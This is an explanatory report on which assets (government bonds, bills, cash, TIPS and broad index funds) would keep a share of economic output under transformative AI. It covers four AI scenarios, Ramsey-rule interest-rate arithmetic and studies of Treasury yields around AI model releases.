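# Which assets would keep a claim on output after transformative AI

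## What it means for a holding to keep its claim on output

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists mostly have in mind the replacement of human labor. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines the term as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people.

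People now draw income from work and from property. The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets as profit, interest, dividends or rent. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, puts the capital share of developed countries at 20 to 40 percent historically, with a recent rise in the US. The US labor share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest recorded level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). It had peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960, according to the series charted in Phillips (*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so most of the fall came before AI could do much paid work. These figures give a starting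 point but are weak evidence about automation.

The premise here is that full automation would send most income to the owners of capital. Trammell expects capital's share of income to approach 100 percent once machines can do all essential work, as do Growiec and colleagues. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out, however, that people may keep paying for human performers, which would leave workers some income.

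The premise concerns capital as a whole, but people own particular assets, such as shares in some companies, a savings account or a house. Trammell counts hammers, microchips, housing in Kansas City and land in Montana as capital, and expects cheap houses to do badly under automation while company shares do well. Total capital income can therefore rise sharply while a given owner gets very little of it.

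### Fixed, residual and physical claims

A claim on output is a legal or physical hold on part of what the economy produces. Claims differ in what the owner is entitled to and in who has to act before the owner gets it.

A fixed claim is a promise of a set sum of money. Bank deposits and most bonds are fixed claims. The UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of macroeconomic terms and definitions* describes bonds as giving an unconditional right to payments that are either fixed or set by contract. The borrower owes the same amount however well or badly its business does, so if its profits rise a hundredfold, the lender still gets only the agreed interest.

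A company share is the standard example of a residual claim, which is a right to whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. According to the IMF's *Draft BPM7 Chapter 5 Classifications of Financial Assets and Liabilities*, a manual for national statisticians, a share generally carries no right to a predetermined amount. Shareholders are paid last, but there is no limit on what they can receive. They also depend on company managers to run the firm honestly and on courts to correct them if they don't. *Keeping capital is the challenge* lists the cases in which the law has to intervene: someone steals the shares, denies the holder a vote, or moves the company's assets into another name.

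A physical claim is ownership of a thing, such as a field or a machine, that the owner can use, rent out or sell. It has no counterparty, meaning no person, firm or state has to make a payment for the claim to have value. Even so, the IMF defines economic assets as resources over which someone enforces ownership rights, and that condition applies to both fields and bonds.

A product's label can mislead customers about what they own. An "allocated" gold account gives the customer ownership of a specific piece of metal, while an "unallocated" account gives them a claim on the institution that runs it, which may go unpaid if the institution fails.

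### Price, purchasing power and fraction of output

Someone who says a holding kept its value may mean that its market price didn't fall, that the money from selling it would buy as many goods as before, or that its value is still as large relative to the economy's total output. Over a long period, a holding can keep its value in one of these senses and lose nearly all of it in another.

*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) tracks one dollar put into each of several kinds of US asset in 1900 and left there until the end of 2025. Over nearly the same period, US output grew by 3.2 percent a year after inflation (Crestmont Research, *GDP-Real Growth by Decade*, 2025), which compounds to a roughly fifty-fold increase. The last column shows each asset's gain in purchasing power divided by fifty.

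| One dollar held from 1900 to the end of 2025 | Money value | Purchasing power, in 1900 dollars | Size relative to US output (1900 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills (short-term government debt) | $69 | $1.80 | about 0.04 |
| Long-term bonds | $284 | $7.50 | about 0.15 |
| Shares | $124,854 | $3,296 | about 65 |

The owner of the Treasury bills ended with 69 times as many dollars, enough to buy nearly twice as many goods. But the holding shrank by about 96 percent relative to the economy, even though the government paid everything it owed.

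The figure for shares describes an imaginary investor who reinvested every dividend, paid no tax and never spent anything. Shareholders as a group could not have done this, because their combined holding would have grown to many times the size of the whole economy. Real shareholders paid taxes and spent their dividends, and their fraction of output grew far less, if it grew at all.

An industry's size doesn't determine how well its owners do. Railroads fell from 63 percent of the US stock market in 1900 to under 1 percent today, yet Dimson and colleagues find that railroad shares beat the market over the period. Investors' returns include the dividends they receive, which are no longer part of the industry's market value, and new companies joining the market reduce the railroads' share of it even if railroad shares hold their value.

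Price and income can also move in opposite directions. Trammell expects the dividends from an index fund to rise under automation but says share prices may fall, because higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay for the same future dividend. Suppose a fund's dividends double while its price-dividend ratio, the price divided by the yearly dividend, drops from 50 to 20. The price falls by a fifth. If output has meanwhile grown by half, the dividend has risen by a third relative to output. An owner who lives on the dividends then has a larger claim on output, even though selling the fund that year would mean a loss.

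Whether a holding needs to keep its purchasing power or its share of total wealth depends on what the money is for. Trammell distinguishes a person's absolute future budget from their place in the future distribution. Purchasing power matters for food, medicine and heating. Relative wealth probably matters for political influence, and it matters for anything whose supply cannot grow with output, such as the world's most beautiful beach, because the very rich would bid up the price. People who fall behind today can work and save their way back, but Trammell thinks full automation would prevent this, so a lost share may be permanent.

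### The arithmetic of a shrinking fraction

Write $A$ for the value of a holding and $Y$ for the economy's yearly output, so that the holder's fraction is $s = A/Y$. Between year 0 and year $T$ the fraction changes as follows:

$$s_T = s_0 \times \frac{A_T/A_0}{Y_T/Y_0}$$

The fraction kept equals the starting fraction times the growth of the holding relative to the growth of output. This is an accounting identity, true by definition whatever theory of the economy one prefers. With steady yearly growth rates $a$ for the holding and $y$ for output it becomes

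$$s_T = s_0 \times \left(\frac{1+a}{1+y}\right)^T$$

Suppose a fixed claim earns 5 percent a year, all of it reinvested, while output grows 30 percent a year. After ten years the claim is 1.63 times its original size and output is 13.8 times its original size, so the claim's share of output has fallen to about 12 percent of its starting value. The share halves roughly every three and a quarter years, and after twenty years it is 1.4 percent of its starting value. If both rates are net of inflation, the holder can still buy 63 percent more after ten years than at the start.

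Growth of 30 percent a year is a drastic assumption. US output rose twenty-fold between 1929 and 2025, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026). At 30 percent a year, the same rise would take less than twelve years.

Both growth rates have to include inflation or both have to leave it out. If the 5 percent includes inflation but the 30 percent does not, and prices rise 3 percent a year, the fraction left after ten years is about 9 percent rather than 12. The holding's growth rate also has to be net of tax and of whatever the owner spends. If the owner spends all the interest, the holding does not grow, and about 7 percent is left after ten years. The example fixes the 5 percent for the whole decade, but someone who lends for short periods could do better if interest rates rise along with growth.

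### How a claim can fail

The most obvious way for a holding to lose its claim on output is default, when the counterparty pays only part of what it owes or nothing at all. Default is a risk for every fixed claim and for arrangements that only look like ownership, such as unallocated gold.

A company dilutes its shareholders when it issues new shares to other people, because each old share becomes a smaller part of the company. This does not necessarily make the old owners poorer, since the company also receives the new investors' money. They lose if the company sells the shares too cheaply or spends the money badly.

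Displacement happens outside the holding, when new firms that the investor does not own take over the market. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote to Chen's specification, models the extreme case. A sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent and halves the ordinary household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less (half of 1.5 is 0.75). The household can buy listed AI stocks, but these offset only part of the loss, because much of the gain goes to founders' stakes and shares in private firms, which the public cannot buy. Some of the winning firms may not exist yet. Chen chose the numbers as inputs and did not estimate them, so the model shows that such a loss is possible but not how likely it is.

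Inflation reduces the real value of fixed claims, because the promised sum stays the same while prices rise. One dollar in 1900 bought what 38 dollars buy today. Dimson and colleagues find that real returns on both shares and bonds have tended to be higher when inflation was lower, even though shares promise no fixed sum.

States can also tax or take what people own. A capital levy is a tax on wealth that a government imposes only at rare and irregular intervals, and expropriation is the taking of property, with or without compensation. According to Investment Officer, the long-run return data include cases of permanent loss, such as Russia. Full automation would make heavier taxes on property more likely, because governments would have little else to tax.

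The last way a holding can lose its claim on output is by losing its scarcity. Some assets earn an economic rent, which is income that exists because the asset is rare and others cannot copy it. Trammell gives the example of a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one of them gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell and earn less from it in total. Their income falls even though every owner keeps full legal title and no one has cheated anyone.

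### Four scenarios

How much each of these dangers matters depends on how AI arrives. The main possibilities fall into four scenarios. These are not forecasts, and one could follow another.

In the competitive AI scenario, many firms supply AI of similar quality and property law holds. Competition pushes the price of AI services down toward what they cost to run, so most of the benefit goes to customers and to owners of whatever AI needs that is hard to get more of. Trammell cites some historical support for this, research finding that most of the profit from new technologies has gone to the owners of things that complement them rather than to the developers. The main risks to a holding in this scenario are displacement and loss of scarcity.

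In the concentrated AI profits scenario, a few firms take most of the gains and property law still holds. Growiec and colleagues think the industry tends toward concentration because training a leading model is very expensive, while a finished one can spread almost at once to all the available hardware. They suspect that developers are keeping prices low to grow quickly and could charge more later, so today's low prices don't show that the industry will stay competitive. How much an investor keeps depends mainly on whether they own a stake in the winning firms, and on what terms.

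In state-controlled AI, governments own the leading firms or direct what they do. Markets could survive this. Trammell imagines AI entrepreneurs competing inside a state that owns all the capital. But private shares might then entitle their owners to little, and people would live on what the state chose to pass on. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank ways of distributing this money by how much control they give citizens. Of the main public schemes, a cash income from the government gives the least control, a state investment fund gives somewhat more, and shares in people's own names give still more. A citizen with only the cash income may be comfortable, but their only claim on output is the political promise to keep paying it.

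In the delayed AI scenario, spending runs far ahead of results. Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, reports that four large US technology companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers and chips. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending across the industry to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027 and flatten out by early 2028, according to 文 (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, a Chinese news report on the banks' forecasts. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects spending to fall about 10 percent in 2028. A plateau alone would not prove that AI had disappointed, since companies also stop building when they have enough. The scenario requires revenue to fall well short of what investors paid for.

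If transformative AI is delayed and output grows at 2.5 percent a year instead of 30, the claim that earns 5 percent grows faster than output, and after ten years its owner's fraction of output is about 27 percent larger than at the start. That assumes the borrower can pay. Some of the borrowers are the companies spending on AI, and JPMorgan expects the AI giants to raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2027.

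## Government bonds and cash

Government bonds, short-term bills and bank deposits are fixed claims, and most people consider them the safest assets to own. The US Treasury promises the buyer of a 30-year bond a fixed interest payment every six months and the bond's face value after thirty years. The buyer of a Treasury bill might pay $99 and receive $100 three months later, with no interest payments in between. A zero-coupon bond works the same way but can run for decades.

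Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, are bonds whose principal (the sum owed) follows the consumer price index. At maturity, the Treasury pays the greater of the adjusted and original principal, according to FRED's *10-Year 0-1/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Note, Due 7/15/2026* (2026). TIPS protect the owner against inflation but don't provide a share in economic growth.

A bank deposit is a debt of the bank. US federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Above that limit, the depositor relies on the bank's assets, which are largely loans to people and businesses. Automation could hurt a bank whose borrowers live on wages, even while output grows.

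### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the prospect of transformative AI should push up real interest rates whether the technology goes well or badly. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. Many of those who expect to be richer would also like to borrow against their future income. In both cases lenders become scarcer, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

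Economists write the growth part of this argument as the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $g$ is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, and $\rho$ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if $\gamma$ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if $\gamma$ is 2.

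The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent today with a dollar lent for a year. The lender has to wait for the money and will be richer when it arrives, so each dollar will be worth less to them. People will lend only if the interest rate makes up for both.

If $\rho$ = 1 percent and $\gamma$ = 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. With $\gamma$ = 2, the rates are 5 and 21 percent. A yearly chance of extinction works like extra impatience, so a risk of 1 percent a year adds about one percentage point to $r$.

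Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates by comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. They found that higher real rates came before faster growth. These periods overlap heavily, so the data contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. The researchers therefore also used professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries to calculate real rates on ordinary bonds, with similar results.

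*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) describes the June 2026 version of this work, which reports that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relation.

The evidence comes mostly from economies that grew far more slowly than the 30 percent a year that Chow and colleagues take as their benchmark for transformative AI. The rule might also fail at such speeds. If people become less sure of their future income, they may save more, which pushes rates down. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that growth can take different forms. If it consists partly of new products, an extra dollar in 2045 might buy things that nobody can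 buy today, and a richer person could value it as much as ever. Andrews and Farboodi note that models with a growing variety of goods can combine fast growth with flat or falling real yields.

### What a rise in rates does to bonds and bills

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to the end. Since the payments are fixed, the yield can rise only if the price falls. Suppose investors come to expect fast growth, and the real yield on a 30-year zero-coupon bond goes from 2.5 percent to 10 percent. A promise of $1,000 was worth $477 before the change and is worth $57 after it. The loss is

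$$1 - \left(\frac{1.025}{1.10}\right)^{30} \approx 88\%$$

A bond that pays 2.5 percent interest each year loses less, about 71 percent, because its owner gets some of the money early and can reinvest it at the new rate. The rise is in the real yield, which inflation protection doesn't offset, so a long-term TIPS falls just as far.

An owner who never sells still bears the loss. After thirty years at 2.5 percent, each dollar has grown to $2.10, while a dollar kept in short bills and then invested at 10 percent would have grown to $17.40. The bondholder ends with 12 percent as much, the same fraction to which the bond's market price fell on the first day.

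The owner of a three-month bill loses less than 2 percent when the yield jumps, and can soon lend again at 10 percent. The bills then keep up with output only if the short-term rate is at least as high as the growth rate. The table shows what happens to a holding of bills over ten years if the owner reinvests all the interest and pays no tax. In the first three rows, $\rho$ is 1 percent and population is constant.

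| Case | Real rate on bills | Growth of output | Fraction of output after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey rule, $\gamma$ = 2 | 21% | 10% | 259 |
| Ramsey rule, $\gamma$ = 1 | 11% | 10% | 109 |
| Ramsey rule, $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 6% | 10% | 69 |
| US record, 1900 to 2025 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 77 |

If the Ramsey rule holds and $\gamma$ is 1 or more, bills keep up with output and may gain on it. The historical record gives reason to doubt this. US output per person grew about 2 percent a year over the period, for which the rule with $\gamma$ = 1 gives a real rate of 3 percent, but bills paid about half a percent. People seem to accept a very low return on something safe that they can sell at any time. If that continues, a holding of bills will shrink as a fraction of output even if the Treasury meets all its obligations.

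Tax and spending make this more likely. At a real rate of 11 percent, a 30 percent tax on the interest would turn the 9 percent gain into a loss of about a fifth. An owner who spent all the interest would keep 39 percent of the original fraction after ten years.

*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the rate might not rise. In its model, people differ in what they own, and AI raises growth from 2 percent to 11 percent while the rate on safe debt falls to nearly zero. A holding of bills would then lose about 65 percent of its share of output in ten years. Long bonds would not crash, since yields at every maturity fall slightly, but their owners' share of output would shrink too.

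### How yields have moved with AI news

Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of these beliefs in the bond market. They measured how Treasury yields changed from six weeks before to six weeks after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors expected AI to bring rapid growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 3 percent.

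Many other things move bond yields, so the researchers repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. With a window of three weeks on either side of a release, the random dates rarely produced falls as large as the real ones, even after a correction for testing many maturities. With the six-week window, the corrected result was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that yields fall around releases is stronger than the evidence that they stay down.

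The researchers then sorted the releases by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed on Metaculus, a site where people post forecasts. The forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly in the 17 cases where it moved earlier, and that fall was significant in both windows. They changed little in the other 13. The pattern held when the researchers dropped any single release, and when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

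Long-term rates have fallen when there was good news about AI progress, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument suggests. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations, which have very different consequences for bondholders.

Investors may have come to expect slower consumption growth, or to think an extreme outcome, either disaster or abundance, is less likely. In a simple model with $\gamma$ = 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth add up to 1.47 points, most of a rich country's normal growth in consumption per person. AI progress seems unlikely to have made investors that pessimistic, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

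Yields on safe bonds could fall even as total output grows faster. In Maresca's model, this can happen when the gains go to shareholders, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds gain nothing or expect their wages to fall, and so save more. Another possible explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi take from Caballero, is a savings glut. AI makes wealthy households wealthier, and they save much of the gain, which pushes up the price of safe assets. In both cases, the price of the bonds would rise while the bondholder's claim shrank relative to output.

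Kung, Lustig and Paron propose instead that AI makes US government debt safer, because faster growth would raise tax revenue. The asset manager PIMCO similarly suggests in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI could help bonds over the medium term through precautionary saving and a better fiscal outlook. Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against the fiscal explanation. The price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, and it should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer. Their data can't show which of the other explanations is right.

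Most of the models that Andrews and Farboodi studied were closed, meaning that the developer keeps the trained parameters secret. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

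Neither the quality of the models nor their distance from the frontier explained the difference, and the results for open models did not clearly differ between Chinese and other developers. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more kinds of firms to invest, and so to borrow, or that investors expect the gains to go to different people. Either explanation would fit the contrast between competitive AI and concentrated AI profits. The rise in yields around open releases is the less certain part of the finding, and in some of Björkegren's tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Still, the results make it risky to treat the yield falls as investors' view of AI as a whole.

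### What yields imply now

Long-term real yields are higher than a year ago. The 10-year real yield rose from 2.06 percent in July 2025 to 2.36 percent in July 2026, against a long-run average of 0.99 percent, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). In September the Treasury sold 10-year TIPS at 2.653 percent, the highest auction yield since 2008, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026), an AI-written item on a Chinese financial news site.

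*10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) gives a still higher figure for early December. That figure is hard to reconcile with the ordinary 10-year yield of 4.85 percent that 24/7 Wall St. reported in *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026). The gap between the two yields would imply inflation of only about 1.9 percent a year, but consumer prices rose 3.4 percent in the year to August.

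The yield on ordinary 30-year Treasuries rose from 4.63 percent in late February to a peak of 5.66 percent in early October, and had fallen to 5.23 percent by November 25, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). A rise of about one percentage point, like the one between February and October, cuts the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about a quarter.

Expected AI growth is only one possible cause of the rise. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) attributed the September sell-off to inflation worries and a large supply of corporate debt. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February was in real rates, which counts against inflation as the main cause. Corporate borrowing fits that pattern better, and some of it is for AI. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin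 on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from March, Halperin mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion and says that such borrowing is probably raising rates already. If so, AI can push up yields through borrowing to build data centers, even if few investors expect transformative growth.

Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75 percent in March. With $\rho$ = 1 percent and $\gamma$ = 1, that corresponds to growth of 1.75 percent a year. Halperin concludes that investors aren't very confident of explosive growth within the next decade or two, though growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect in interest rates.

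Yields near today's level mean that investors don't confidently expect a boom, but they could still see a substantial minority chance of one. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2 to 10 percent twenty years from now, the 30-year real yield would be about 5.7 percent by the same formula. If they gave the jump a 10 percent chance and otherwise expected 2 percent growth forever, the yield would be about 3.2 percent, only 0.2 percentage points higher than with no chance of a jump.

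In the January 2023 post preceding their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish allowed that markets might instead be badly underestimating how soon advanced AI will arrive. Long bonds would then be overpriced, and their owners would lose money when other investors changed their minds.

### Cash when prices rise or fall

Transformative AI could lead to unintended inflation, which would reduce what cash and deposits that pay no interest can buy. Halperin points out that if AI raises the natural rate of interest, the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps, a central bank that doesn't raise its own rate enough will cause inflation.

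AI could also push prices down. If it makes software, legal advice and medical diagnosis very cheap to produce, the same deposit will buy more of them. But most central banks aim for inflation of about 2 percent. If the prices of AI-made goods and services are falling, average prices can rise by 2 percent only if other prices, such as the price of a haircut, rise by more than that.

Halperin thinks central banks should let the average price fall when firms become more productive. In Halperin's example, one of a town's 100 firms becomes more productive and cuts its price. To keep the average steady, the other 99 would have to raise theirs. Changing prices costs money, so it is cheaper to let the average fall. The resulting policy is close to targeting nominal GDP, which is total output measured in current dollars.

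The central bank's choice of target matters a great deal to anyone who holds cash, because the share of output that a dollar represents depends only on nominal GDP. Suppose real output grows 10 percent a year for ten years. If the central bank keeps inflation at 2 percent, nominal GDP grows about 12 percent a year, and the share of output represented by cash that earns no interest falls to 32 percent of its starting level. If the central bank instead holds nominal GDP growth to 4 percent, prices fall by more than 5 percent a year. The cash then buys 75 percent more goods at the end of the decade, but its share of output still falls to 68 percent of its starting level.

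TIPS protect their owners against both inflation and deflation, though less well against deflation. Suppose inflation has raised a bond's principal from $1,000 to $1,300. If prices then fall, the Treasury reduces the principal, and the guarantee of the original sum helps only if the adjusted principal drops below $1,000. A newly issued TIPS therefore gives better protection against deflation than an old one.

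Bond prices give some hints about whether investors expect inflation to rise or fall. Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary Treasuries outperformed TIPS at long maturities around AI model releases, which suggests that expected inflation fell. In Björkegren's data, expected inflation fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones.

### Public debt when wages shrink

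All of this assumes that the Treasury pays, which it can do because it can tax. The US government gets most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on wages and salaries. Full automation would remove most of that tax base.

A state that taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 10 percent collects about 18 percent of output if wages are 55 percent of output, and about 11 percent if wages shrink to 5 percent. But if output has grown 10 percent a year for a decade, the smaller percentage brings in about 50 percent more revenue than before, after inflation, which would make debts from before the boom easier to repay.

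The danger is that wages fall before output rises much. If wages drop to 25 percent of output while output has grown by only a fifth, the state's revenue falls by about 10 percent. The state would then have to service its debt just when many people who had lost their jobs needed support.

When interest rates rise, the Treasury gains what holders of its existing long bonds lose, because it keeps paying them the old, lower rate. But it has to refinance maturing debt at the new rate. Suppose the state in the example starts with debt equal to one year's output, never adds to it, and ends the decade paying a real rate of 11 percent on all of it instead of 3 percent. Interest would then take 39 percent of its revenue, up from 16 percent. The burden would be much lighter if safe rates stayed below the growth rate, because debt would then shrink relative to output even if the state borrowed to pay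 the interest. Panageas (2026), in *The Risk-free Rate and the Risk-adjusted Growth Rate*, finds some support for this possibility in bonds the French government once issued, whose payments followed the growth of the whole economy. Their prices implied a risk-adjusted growth rate above the rate on safe debt.

The state could also tax capital income more heavily. In the example, raising the rate from 10 to 18 percent would bring revenue back to its old share of output. Staying solvent would therefore not require a very large tax increase, but the increase would be politically difficult because the people who would have to pay it own nearly everything and could resist or move their assets abroad.

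If the US government could not raise enough money to pay its debts, it would probably create dollars rather than miss a payment, since it borrows in its own currency. Holders of ordinary bonds and cash would therefore be more likely to lose through inflation, as creditors of many governments have in the past. Holders of TIPS, Treasury bonds indexed to inflation, would be safer, unless the government changed the index or refused to pay.

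How the gains from AI are distributed would affect the tax base. If the AI market is competitive, much of the benefit reaches customers as lower prices rather than appearing as profit, so the state might have to tax spending or land. If AI profits are concentrated in a few places, there is plenty to tax, provided the state is strong enough to collect it. A state that controlled AI would receive the income directly and could easily pay its debts, but its creditors would have little power to make it do so.

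In the delayed AI scenario, wages remain the main tax base and the traditional case for bonds still holds. If the economy grew at 2.5 percent a year, an investor could buy 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.75 percent and, by reinvesting the interest at the same rate and paying no tax, own a share of output after thirty years about 8 percent larger than at the start.

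## Broad index funds

A share index is a list of companies with a weight for each, and an index fund buys shares in those proportions. An investor in the fund gets a part of every company's dividends, less a small fee, without having to guess which companies will do well.

The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies. To join it, a company needs a US headquarters, a listing on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, and a profit over the past year, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking megacap IPOs* (2026). A world fund also holds shares in companies outside the US, in both rich and emerging economies, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which an S&P 500 fund leaves out.

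Neither fund owns private companies, family farms or people's homes. Both also own less of a newly listed company than its size would suggest. Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) explains that indexes weight a company by its free float, the shares that the public can buy. If a company is worth $1 trillion but its founders, staff and early investors keep 94 percent of the shares, it gets the weight of a $60 billion company.

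The number of companies in an index makes it look more diversified than it is. In late 2025 the ten largest companies made up roughly 40 percent of the S&P 500, and most of them were technology companies with a large stake in AI. A world fund is less concentrated, but US companies make up more than half of it. In the delayed AI scenario, if companies that made up 40 percent of a fund lost half their value and the rest held steady, the fund would lose a fifth of its value.

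Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, judge that the largest listed AI infrastructure companies have real revenue and high margins to support their prices. They see bubble-like pricing mainly in private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-center projects. Index funds mostly own the large listed companies. But some of those companies' revenue comes from spending by the weaker ones, so a bust would probably hurt index funds too.

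### Why prices can fall while dividends rise

The price of a share is what investors will pay today for all its future dividends. Suppose next year's dividend is $D$, dividends grow at a rate $g$ forever after, and investors discount future money at a rate $r$. The price is then

$$P = \frac{D}{1+r} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \dots = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

as long as $r$ is greater than $g$. Faster growth makes future dividends larger, which raises the price. But under the Ramsey rule, $r = \rho + \gamma g$, it also raises the discount rate. Putting the rule into the formula gives

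$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{\rho + (\gamma - 1)g}$$

If $\rho$ is 1 percent, $\gamma$ is 2 and growth is 2 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent and the price-dividend ratio is about 33. If investors learn that growth will be 10 percent permanently, the discount rate rises to 21 percent and the ratio falls to about 9. This good news about growth means that someone who sells that day gets 73 percent less than they would have the day before.

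After ten years, dividends are 2.6 times their starting level, compared with 1.2 times in the slow economy. But the share price takes about 14 years to return to its old level, and about 17 to catch up with its path under slow growth.

If total output also grows 10 percent a year, an owner who spends the dividends keeps the same income relative to output. An owner who reinvests them gains, because the dividend yield is now 11 percent instead of 3, so each dividend buys many more shares. The number of shares this owner holds grows 10 percent a year, and after a decade their dividend income is 2.6 times as large relative to output. A 30-year zero-coupon bond, whose payment is fixed, would lose almost 99 percent of its price if its yield rose from 5 to 21 percent.

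The fall in share prices depends on some strong assumptions. If the boom lasts 20 years and growth then returns to 2 percent, the ratio falls to about 12 instead of 9. If investors demand an extra 3 percentage points for the risk of holding shares, the ratio falls from 17 to 7. Automation could also make dividends jump by moving income from workers to companies. If capital's share of income rose from 40 to 100 percent, and listed companies kept the same fraction of capital income, dividends would jump 2.5-fold and prices would fall by only about a third. Dividends would have to jump 3.7-fold to prevent any fall.

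The result reverses if $\gamma$ is less than 1. Interest rates then rise by less than growth does, so faster growth raises share prices.

| $\gamma$ | $\rho$ | Price-dividend ratio at 2% growth | Price-dividend ratio at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 33 | 9 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 20 | 100 |

The last row needs a higher $\rho$ because the formula gives no finite price at 1 percent.

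In an appendix to their January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish say that economists disagree about which case applies, and cite John Cochrane's argument that faster growth lowers share prices in practice. They state the condition in terms of the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another and equals $1/\gamma$ in this formula. They write that faster growth lowers prices when this elasticity is above one, but it actually does so when the elasticity is below one.

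Chow and colleagues conclude that share prices are a poor guide to when investors expect advanced AI. They also point out that shares would be worth nothing if AI killed everyone. At 2 percent growth, an extinction risk of 1 percent a year would reduce the price-dividend ratio from 33 to 25.

Chen shows that the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio is historically high. If $\gamma$ is 2, the high ratio is hard to reconcile with a confident expectation of explosive growth, and so are Treasury yields. But companies now also pay shareholders by buying back shares, which makes the ratio higher than it would be if they paid all that money as dividends.

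### How new firms shrink an index owner's fraction

Historically, the companies in a fund have grown more slowly than the economy, although the price formula was applied on the assumption that they keep pace. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) compared the S&P 500's dividends per share with total US dividends over about half a century. Dividends per share grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly, mostly because new companies kept joining the index. William Bernstein and Robert Arnott had earlier named this effect the "two percent dilution".

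Suppose all listed companies are worth $100 billion together and an investor owns 1 percent of them through an index fund. A new company worth $25 billion joins the index. The fund sells some of its old shares to buy the new ones, so if the old companies keep their value, the investor still has $1 billion of shares but owns only 0.8 percent of the market. If the new company took customers from the old ones and their value fell to $90 billion, the investor would have $900 million and own 0.78 percent.

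An owner's fractional stake that shrinks 2 percent a year halves in about 35 years. At a dividend yield of 3 percent, owners could keep their stake constant by reinvesting two-thirds of their dividends.

AI could make the process much faster. If new firms took a tenth of all profits each year while the economy grew 10 percent a year, dividends from today's companies would not grow. In the worked example, reinvesting dividends increased the owner's number of shares by 10 percent a year, so an owner who reinvested everything could still roughly keep up. An owner who spent the dividends would lose about two-thirds of their fraction in ten years.

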